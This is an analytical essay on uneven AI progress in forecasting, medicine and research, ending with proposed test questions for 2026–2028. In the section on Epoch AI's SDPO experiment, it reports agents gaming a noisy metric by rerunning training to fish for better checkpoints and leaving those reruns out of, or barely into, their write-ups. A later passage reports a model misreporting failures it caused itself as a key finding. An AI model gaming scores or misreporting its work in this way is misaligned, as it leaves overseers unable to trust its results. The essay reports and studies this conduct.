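Most of the improvement came from better use of evidence. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. The articles that the trained model found improved various models' forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016.

### Leaks from the future

Training and testing on past events both fail if later information leaks in. The model may have read about the outcome in pretraining, or a search engine may return an article that has since been updated. Restricting searches by date may not prevent this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only after the pandemic began. The choice of question can also give the answer away. A test written in 2025 that uses only settled questions might ask,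 as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had already died.

Even a small leak can greatly improve a forecasting score. Suppose a model would give an event a 30% chance without a leak, but a partly remembered report of the outcome raises its forecast to 65%. If the event happened, the Brier score improves from 0.49 to about 0.12, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would give. This calculation follows *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which also found that the standard test for leakage doesn't work. The test compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training data ends. It indicated leaks in four of five leading models, even though all the questions were settled too late for any leak to be possible.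 Models legitimately know more about the period just before their training data ends, and the test can't distinguish this from a leak.

Leaked answers also spoil training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had AI write forecasting questions from about 248,000 old news articles because they considered it too slow to wait for new events. More than 40% of the questions the AI selected contained the answer. A model trained on the uncleaned questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After cleaning and filtering, 52,183 questions remained, and training on them made a small model competitive with much larger ones.

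Turtel and colleagues used each question once, in date order, because a model that sees a question again has already learned the outcome. This considerably reduces the data available for training, whereas a model can practice on the same mathematics problem many times.

### What training on outcomes achieves

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 1,265 later questions from the betting site Polymarket:

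| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably far larger, and closed 39% of the gap that had separated it from the market before training. Part of that improvement came from combining seven forecasts. The result still counts against the strict reading of verifiability, because the model learned from noisy rewards based on outcomes that had originally taken days or months to arrive. But such training was still far from matching a good crowd in 2025.

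A developer can even train a model on live events, but only using questions that settle quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an agent that made forecasts about open questions, learned from the outcomes, and improved over eight consecutive days of training.

### The race with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which avoids most leaks by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Every two weeks, ForecastBench sets 250 "market" questions from forecasting and betting sites and 250 "dataset" questions, which a program writes from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

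*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (October 2025), gave superforecasters a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* repeated the November estimate early in 2026 with a narrower interval. The table compares these projections, with a separate trend for each kind of question, to the results in the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July.

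| Questions | Projected in October 2025 | Projected in early 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI drew level in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | One named system ranked higher by July 2026 |
| All | November 2026 | November 2026 | Several systems statistically tied by July 2026 |

The projection was about right, or if anything a few months too late. The leading AI system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was statistically tied with the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. However, Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting AI, reported that same month that the superforecasters' median still ranked first overall. It scored 69.3% on the benchmark's newer scale, on which answering 50% to every question would score 50%.

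The human baseline dates from 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions, and every AI system since then has answered different ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The market questions are also flawed, because systems on the main leaderboard may see the market's forecast. In 2025, GPT-4.5 mostly copied that forecast, with a correlation of 0.994.

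Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has people and AI answer the same questions in the same season, which removes the first of these problems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points per question. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Bots have done at least as well in the open Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August a bot led the Cup and bots held five of the top ten places.

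AI went from clearly behind to roughly level in about a year. It is hard to say how much of this came from practice on settled questions. Cassi's system searches for news, has several models forecast and has another weigh their reasoning, and none of these steps requires special training. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If that is right, general ability accounts for most of the gain, and special training and tools together brought the result forward by about six months. Data abundance, the task-horizon explanation and the looser reading of verifiability all gave reasons to expect fast progress in forecasting, so the result mainly counts against the strict reading of verifiability.

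AI's forecasting record also has gaps. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions settled so far lean towards the shortest periods, so the tie is weak evidence about forecasts several years out. Archives may help least when the future stops resembling the past. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it went on to do.

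### Questions an archive cannot score

Forecasting the effects of a choice is harder to learn from past events. If the Republicans win an election, for example, nobody can score a forecast of whether a Democratic win would have made a stock market crash more likely. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts think models still trail the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now trying the strategy game Freeciv because it can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

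Medicine has the same division, and I think it matters more there than the delay does.

Diagnosis is like ordinary forecasting. Later tests often establish what a patient had, whatever the first doctor thought, so a developer can use old records to score any number of guesses. Choosing a treatment is like making a conditional forecast, because the record shows only what happened under the treatment the doctor chose. The record can also mislead. Patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards, so a model that doesn't account for how sick they were could wrongly predict that intensive care is harmful.

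### A right diagnosis and a healthier patient

AI diagnosis has advanced quickly. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

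The second comparison is more useful because few doctors often see the kind of case that journals publish as puzzles. In it, the AI's lead shrank from 47 points to 33, which is still very large. But every case had a known diagnosis and nobody was treated based on the answers, so the study measures only agreement with an answer key.

A correct diagnosis does not always lead to a better outcome. Suppose the AI's 33-point lead carried over to a real emergency department, that a corrected diagnosis changed the treatment in 30% of cases, and that the new treatment changed the outcome in 20% of those. Only about 2 patients in 100 would benefit. That would be a major benefit, but hard to detect. A trial would need about 30 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 47% to 80%, but about 3,200 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in bad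 outcomes from 10% to 8%.

### Trials with real patients

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, shows the same contrast in practice. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and tested AI Consult, a tool that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards showed no statistically significant difference. The tool may not have affected recovery, or an improvement may have been hard to detect because most primary care patients get better anyway.

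Results from the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening took longer. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by radiologists either in the usual way or with AI support. By 2023 it had reported that screening with AI found more cancers, but this alone could not show a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better measure is how many women develop cancer between screenings, and those results appeared in *The Lancet* only in January 2026. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support was no worse, but the 12% difference could easily be due to chance. Measuring any effect on deaths would take many more years. MASAI also tested a system that reads images, so its results are only weak evidence about language models that advise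 on treatment.

### Does delay limit ability or only proof?

Models have improved quickly at forecasting and diagnosis, where archives gave developers known answers to train and test on. The prediction that progress would be slow because outcomes take time was therefore wrong. The delay has mostly made it harder to prove how good the models are. The looser reading of verifiability and the data-abundance explanation both fit this well, and these results can't separate them, because each question with a known answer provides both training data and a way to check a model's answer.

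Treatment is different, because archived records don't show how a patient would have done on a treatment they didn't receive. Randomised trials address this by giving comparable groups of patients different treatments and recording what happens to each group. A model could learn from completed trials by reading each trial's plan, predicting which treatment did better and having its prediction scored against the result. But each trial takes years and yields only a few answers, so the model would have little to practise on. Delay therefore probably does slow learning about treatment, unless skill at diagnosis and general medical knowledge carry over to choosing treatments.

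A trial that enrols patients during 2027 and follows each for a year could report around the end of 2028. One that follows them for five years could not report until the 2030s, so even if a model already chooses better cancer treatments, that would remain unproven until then.

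## Solving set problems and choosing research questions

A clinical trial has a planned end, but there is no set date for judging a research question, because its worth depends on what other people later build on the answer. A solution to a set problem is much easier to judge. Mathematicians had long known what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean could check the one that AI produced. But when Bernhard Riemann proposed this conjecture about prime numbers in 1859, no similar check could have shown that it would be worth 167 years of other people's effort.

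The verifiability explanation therefore predicts a lasting gap between solving problems and choosing them. The task-horizon explanation predicts a gap only if the whole project counts as the task, since picking a question may take an afternoon but finding out whether it was a good one takes months. A six-month project is about 1,000 hours of work, 25 times GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon. Horizons will reach 1,000 hours in early 2028 if they double every 3.6 months, or in mid-2029 if they double every seven. The data-abundance explanation predicts a smaller gap, because papers and their citations record which questions turned out fruitful.

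### The parts of research

Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A coarser division into five parts is enough to see where a developer could find a score to train on.

| Part of research | Possible score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a question | Experts' ratings of the proposal | Experts have to guess what would come of it |
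| Judging its promise | Later citations, or use by other researchers | Takes years, and depends on fame and fashion |
| Choosing a method | Improvement over an existing method | Each comparison needs a full experiment |
| Carrying out the work | Whether the code runs and the results repeat | Sound code can still test the wrong thing |
| Recognising the important result | Agreement with specialists | Few people know any one question well |

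Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) reports that AI researchers considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They made that judgement before agents could run a research project, so later experiments are a fair test of it.

Being hard to check is not the same as being new. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats these as separate obstacles and estimates how much human effort a task still needs when AI does the work:

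effort per decision = n × (1 − 0.8v) + 0.05 × (1 − v) + 0.02

Here n is the share of decisions that the model can't predict from what it already knows, and v runs from 0 (no automatic checking) to 1 (complete checking). One unit of effort is what it takes to tell the model what to do in one new case. If 80% of decisions are new, the effort is 0.18 with complete checking and 0.87 with none. A hard theorem and a choice of research direction may be equally new, but if only the theorem can be checked automatically, the formula gives it about a fifth as much human effort. The constants are assumptions, not measurements, so the size of the difference means little.

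### Ideas that look good until someone tries them

On paper, experts often rate AI's research ideas highly. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas deserve it. For each topic, an AI system had generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Human experts had written ideas too. The researchers assigned ideas from both sources at random to 43 experts, who carried them out, and compared reviewers' scores before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

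| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 and the human ideas at 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas' apparent lead was false, but not that the human ideas were better. Si and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the experts' changes had made the ideas worse.

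A developer who used reviewers' ratings of proposals as the reward in RL would teach a model to write proposals that reviewers overrate. To avoid this, the developer would have to score the finished research, which takes far longer.

The ideas came from models that are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

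### Agents working on unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined what agents do when given a good research question. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

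For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the model's own use, separate credits for experiments, and internet access. It could also ask AI reviewers for comments. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They repaired broken computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Twelve of the study's collaborators had made predictions beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. The median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance.

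The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did worse once an idea ran into difficulty. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Neither agent spent even half of its model budget, and neither started again from scratch, although both had time.

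The data-abundance explanation can account for both halves of this result. Published papers contain many sensible opening hypotheses, but they rarely describe how a researcher decided that a failed test had been too small to count. The verifiability explanation also fits the second half, because nobody can quickly score a decision to persist. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could train one copy of a model on the full records of abandoned and rescued projects, and another by RL on experts' verdicts about finished work. The first copy should improve more if missing records are the problem.

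The study has clear limits. It covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have led them to write up failures. But a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had much the same faults. That agent made one real improvement by finding a dataset in which the change had occurred naturally, but it then ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left.

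### Can AI reviewers supply the missing score?

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed fatal flaws next to minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

Kirgis and colleagues see a possible way forward in this. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can produce good research, a developer could use the reviewer as a verifier in RL. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have got these two right, even though its J, the measure of verifier accuracy used earlier, would be zero. Testing the reviewer properly would require good papers as well as bad ones.

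Human reviewers set a modest standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The results imply that a second committee would accept about half of the papers the first accepted and about 17% of those it rejected. If we treat the first committee's decisions as correct, the second has a J of about 0.33, almost the same as that of the lawyers who compared legal drafts. The second committee could be more accurate about real quality than this suggests, since some of the disagreement comes from the first committee's mistakes.

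AI reviewers may also focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do, according to evidence cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). RL with such a reviewer could produce sound papers on dull questions.

### Rediscovering a recent method

In October, Epoch AI ran an experiment in which the goal had a numerical score but the agents had to think of the method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

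GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, or 15% after adjusting for its much slower training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The result doesn't clearly count against the verifiability explanation, even though the agents could measure their progress and still made little. Each score took a long training run, so checking was neither fast nor cheap, and the task lacked two of the properties on Wei's list. The score was also noisy, and both agents exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. Fable 5 mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

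Two newer models failed to match SDPO even though they had probably read the SDPO paper during training, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents had dropped their best ideas. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Models' good engineering therefore can't be cleanly separated from their poor judgement when the engineering is itself a long series of uncertain experiments.

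### Recognising the important result

Epoch AI's tests of everyday work include the last part of research, deciding which result matters. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October test covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

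In November, Hong found that no model met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's general capability index, so general ability does not explain the 17-point difference. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for using a model as the judge in training, because the model would reward work like its own.

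### Learning promise from citations

Citations could provide a score that doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. A developer could take pairs of papers from the same field and year, show a model only the question and plan behind each one, and reward it for picking the paper that other researchers later cited more. The trained model could then score new ideas. Developers use the same method to train forecasting models, and there are a great many papers to train on.

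Citations are a flawed measure of a question's worth, though. Famous authors and fashionable topics attract them, and a model could learn to recognise those instead of judging the question. Pairing papers by field and year removes only part of this bias. Counting how many researchers use a method would be stricter, since many citations only mention a paper in passing, but it would leave far fewer examples. A model may also remember which papers became famous, a leak like those that spoil forecasting tests.

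Selection causes a deeper problem, because every paper in the archive began with a question somebody thought worth pursuing and ended in results somebody thought worth publishing. A model trained on these papers would learn to tell successful papers from less successful ones, but a researcher has to tell promising questions from the much larger number that lead nowhere. Si and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters, because the AI-generated ideas they studied lost their appeal only when people carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists a reward model for the outcomes of carried-out ideas as an open problem.

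If training on citations worked anyway, that would support the data-abundance explanation over the strict reading of verifiability. Such training should then work best in old fields with long citation records and worst in new ones. AI research is a hard case because the field has often abandoned the methods described in papers with five years of citations.

### Trying many questions instead of choosing

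Another view is that choosing problems well matters less as solving them gets cheaper. A mathematician has time for only a limited number of problems and must pick them carefully, but a company with thousands of agents can try them all and keep the solutions that work. The search through 353 open Erdős problems followed this approach, as do automated laboratories.

Research is getting faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with randomly assigned models had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a small pilot, and its task had a clear numerical goal. If the same speed-up applied to whole projects, a team could try about 1.8 times as many questions in a year.

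There are also early signs that AI can choose worthwhile directions for itself. The yeast system at Chalmers picks its own questions. Training a model on narrow harmful advice can make it misbehave broadly, but the agent working on personas in Kirgis and colleagues' study found that training only on the style of a misbehaving model did not. This finding interested the original authors. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists original academic research, "actually interesting and useful", among the things that the management professor Ethan Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) sees creativity and judgement in a video that the model made when he asked for the most impressive thing it could create. These are one or two people's opinions of single results, and a specialist's interest in a result is weaker evidence of its value than further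 work that builds on it.

A simple calculation shows how far numbers can replace judgement. Suppose the worth of possible questions follows a bell curve, and a researcher picks the question with the best score out of a group. On average:

gain over a random question = r × m

The expected gain is r × m standard deviations, where r is the correlation between a question's score and its real worth, and m is how many standard deviations above average the top score is expected to be, about 1.54 for 10 questions and 3.24 for 1,000. With r = 0.3, choosing from 10 questions gains 0.46 and choosing from 1,000 gains 0.97. With r = 0.6, choosing from 10 gains 0.92. Doubling the accuracy of judgement therefore raises the gain almost as much as having 100 times as many questions. Large searches do better than this if a few questions are worth vastly more than the rest, as often seems true in science.

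Answering every question would raise r, because people judge results better than proposals, but somebody must still read the results. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test called First Proof, for which mathematicians contributed ten research problems. The best system got six or seven basically right. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 to produce, and paid experts met for two days to grade the attempts, which one organiser called "a painful, thankless task". Lean can remove much of that work in mathematics, but it can't rate a theorem's importance.

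*The Novelty Bottleneck* compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing. If choosing questions and judging results take a fifth of researchers' time, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If AI made solving problems much faster, choosing questions and judging results would become more important because they would take up nearly all the remaining time.

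People chose most of the celebrated problems that AI solved in 2026, including the unit distance conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem. This fits the forecast of a lasting gap but only weakly supports it, because mathematicians celebrate solutions they have wanted for decades. A question that a model posed in 2026 could not be famous yet, however good it was. A fairer comparison would use questions of the same age. Specialists and a model could each propose 100 new questions in one field, and other researchers could choose which to pursue without knowing who had posed them. If they chose the model's questions as often, and the finished work turned out as well, the gap that Si and colleagues found would have closed.

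## Writing questions for 2026 to 2028 that separate the explanations

A question helps separate the explanations if their supporters give clearly different probabilities before anyone knows the answer. The task doesn't have to be hard or impressive. For example, a contest between specialists and a model to pose better research questions would be informative because the verifiability explanation predicts that people will keep their lead, while the commercial-effort explanation does not. Most forecasting questions about AI are less useful for this purpose.

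### What one answer teaches

Suppose a laboratory plants two kinds of fault in its experiments: faults from published guides, and faults that its technicians recognise but nobody has written down. Will an AI system that can order further tests find the unwritten faults nearly as often as the published ones? A supporter of the verifiability explanation might give this an 80% chance, because the system can check each guess. A supporter of the tacit-knowledge explanation might give it 20%. An observer who starts with no favourite can update on the answer with Bayes' rule:

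new weight = old weight × probability of the answer / total of these products for all five explanations

| Explanation | Weight before | Probability of yes | Weight after yes | Weight after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Data abundance | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Tacit knowledge | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Task horizon | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Commercial effort | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

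After a yes, the products add up to 0.46, so verifiability's share is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. A second, independent yes with the same probabilities would raise it to 0.50. The last two explanations gain slightly from a yes, even though their supporters didn't commit to a prediction, because two of their rivals did worse. Since several explanations can be partly right, a weight is best treated as how much to rely on an explanation for the next forecast.

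If supporters of all five explanations had given "yes" a 90% chance, every weight would stay at 0.20 whatever the answer, because even a surprising "no" would count equally against all five.

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), for example, experts and superforecasters considered which test results would change their minds about whether AI progress would become three times as fast. They agreed that AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would shift their forecasts little, because many already expected it by 2027. Success at open-ended, month-long projects would shift them more, bringing the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

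### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce an observer's uncertainty about the explanations, averaged over the possible answers. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with probability p is:

U(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. With equal weights on the explanations:

expected gain = U(average of the five probabilities) − average of the five values of U

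In the laboratory example, the five probabilities average 0.46, which has an uncertainty of 0.995 bits. The uncertainties of the five probabilities, calculated separately, average 0.865 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.13 bits. If all five probabilities were 0.9, the two uncertainty figures would be equal and the gain would be zero.

If five explanations are equally likely, an observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty and would need at least 18 questions as informative as the laboratory one to resolve it. Even 1,000 questions with the same forecasts as that one could not separate task horizon from commercial effort, because supporters of both explanations give the outcome the same probability. A good set therefore needs questions that separate different pairs of explanations.

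### A procedure

1. Choose two kinds of work that differ in one property and are otherwise alike.
2. Rate both on all five properties before anyone tests a model on them.
3. Fix the measure, the date and the source that will settle the question.
4. Ask supporters of each explanation for a probability, and drop the question if their answers are close together.
5. Publish the wording, ratings and probabilities before the result.

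The first step is easiest within a single field. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify from the rest, and identifies those within that group that need no new ideas. A question writer could compare these with software tasks of the same length that only a senior engineer can judge, so that the two sets differ in how easy they are to check.

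The raters in the second step should not know the forecasts. They could estimate how long a skilled person takes, count the human records, compare newcomers with experienced staff, measure how accurately a grader can score the work, and ask developers what they have bought.

The measure in the third step has to include its scale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points (23 against 22), but the longer tasks improved more in odds of success (3.6-fold against 2.9-fold). A question about which improved more could therefore resolve either way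 unless it specified the scale.

The statistical method can also change a question's answer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons. A 50% horizon of 12 hours could fall to 7.8 hours, which would change the answer to "Does the horizon exceed 10 hours?" from yes to no.

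The source that resolves a question should have no stake in the answer. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI decided whether it had met that goal, the answer would be of little use to anyone else. Outsiders should also be able to inspect the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

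For the fourth step, the question writer should ask people directly, because their general outlook is a poor guide to their answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who thinks benchmarks measure little that matters can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

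### Ten questions

The questions below cover each kind of work examined so far, plus chess and computer use. Several require a new test. "Leading model" means the public model ranked highest on Epoch AI's general capability index when the test begins.

1. **Proof.** Take 200 of Erdős's problems that are still open on 1 January 2028. By 30 June 2028, will an agent that must deliver its proofs in Lean solve more of them than the same agent, on the same budget, writing in prose without a proof checker? Mathematicians who don't know the forecasts would mark the prose and check that each Lean statement matches its problem. In May 2026, the best agent solved 9 of 353 in Lean, and nobody has run a matching test in prose.

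2. **Law.** By 31 December 2028, will lawyers choosing blind between a leading model's advice and a senior lawyer's prefer the model's at least 47% of the time? The test would use 1,000 independent choices on matters governed by a loose standard, and a law school could run it. No current figure exists. In the nearest study, lawyers comparing two drafts agreed with the majority 66.2% of the time.

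3. **Writing.** A university trains two copies of one model at equal cost, one by RL with rubrics and the other by imitating published stories. By 30 June 2028, will blind readers prefer the rubric-trained copy's stories more than half the time? No such comparison exists for stories. In the HealthBench experiment, rubric training beat imitation of experts, but a rubric did the scoring.

4. **Driverless cars.** If Waymo resumes driverless freeway rides by 30 June 2027, will it issue another recall over closed lanes or construction zones by 30 June 2028? The US road safety regulator's public database would settle this. Waymo issued two such recalls in 2026.

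5. **Laboratory work.** A laboratory plants 50 published faults and 50 that only its technicians know. By 31 December 2027, will an AI system identify the unpublished faults at least 80% as often as the published ones? The laboratory would publish its list of faults afterwards. There is no baseline yet. On written protocols with a planted error, one of the best systems finds 63.2%.

6. **Forecasting.** By 31 December 2028, will the Forecasting Research Institute's results show AI ahead of superforecasters on ordinary questions but behind them on conditional ones? In July 2026, the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, models had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

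7. **Medicine.** Take 200 randomised trials that find a clear difference between two treatments and report it between 1 January and 30 September 2028. Will a leading model, given only the trial plans in December 2027, pick the better treatment at least as often as a panel of specialists? The published results would settle the question by the end of 2028. There is no baseline yet for treatment, although AI already leads physicians at diagnosis in simulated cases.

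8. **Research judgement.** By 31 December 2027, will METR report that its researchers found at least a quarter of one model's designs for new AI tests useful? They have found none useful so far. But models are improving at this task. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America.

9. **Computer use.** Take the newest model for which METR, or another group using its method, has measured time horizons in both software and computer use. On 31 December 2028, will its computer-use horizon be more than a tenth of its software horizon? In early 2025, computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

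10. **Chess.** On 31 December 2027, will the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ by more than 400 points in the Lichess ranking, counting only models with at least 50 games? The gap between the highest and lowest of the three is now 376 points, though two of those ratings rest on only 11 and 13 games.

The probabilities in the next table are illustrative. Supporters of each explanation should replace them with their own.

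| Question | Verifiability | Data abundance | Tacit knowledge | Task horizon | Commercial effort | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof | 80% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.12 |
| 2. Law | 25% | 75% | 15% | 65% | 65% | 0.18 |
| 3. Writing | 70% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 4. Driverless cars | 25% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.11 |
| 5. Laboratory work | 80% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.13 |
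| 6. Forecasting | 65% | 55% | 40% | 15% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 7. Medicine | 35% | 50% | 20% | 70% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 8. Research judgement | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 9. Computer use | 70% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 0.14 |
| 10. Chess | 25% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.08 |

The driverless-car probabilities depend on whether simulated practice can make up for the shortage of real closures. The task-horizon explanation implies that the answer to the computer-use question is no, because horizons in the two fields had been growing at similar rates. Errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of about 2.3, which is too little to explain a change from 40 times shorter to less than 10 times shorter.

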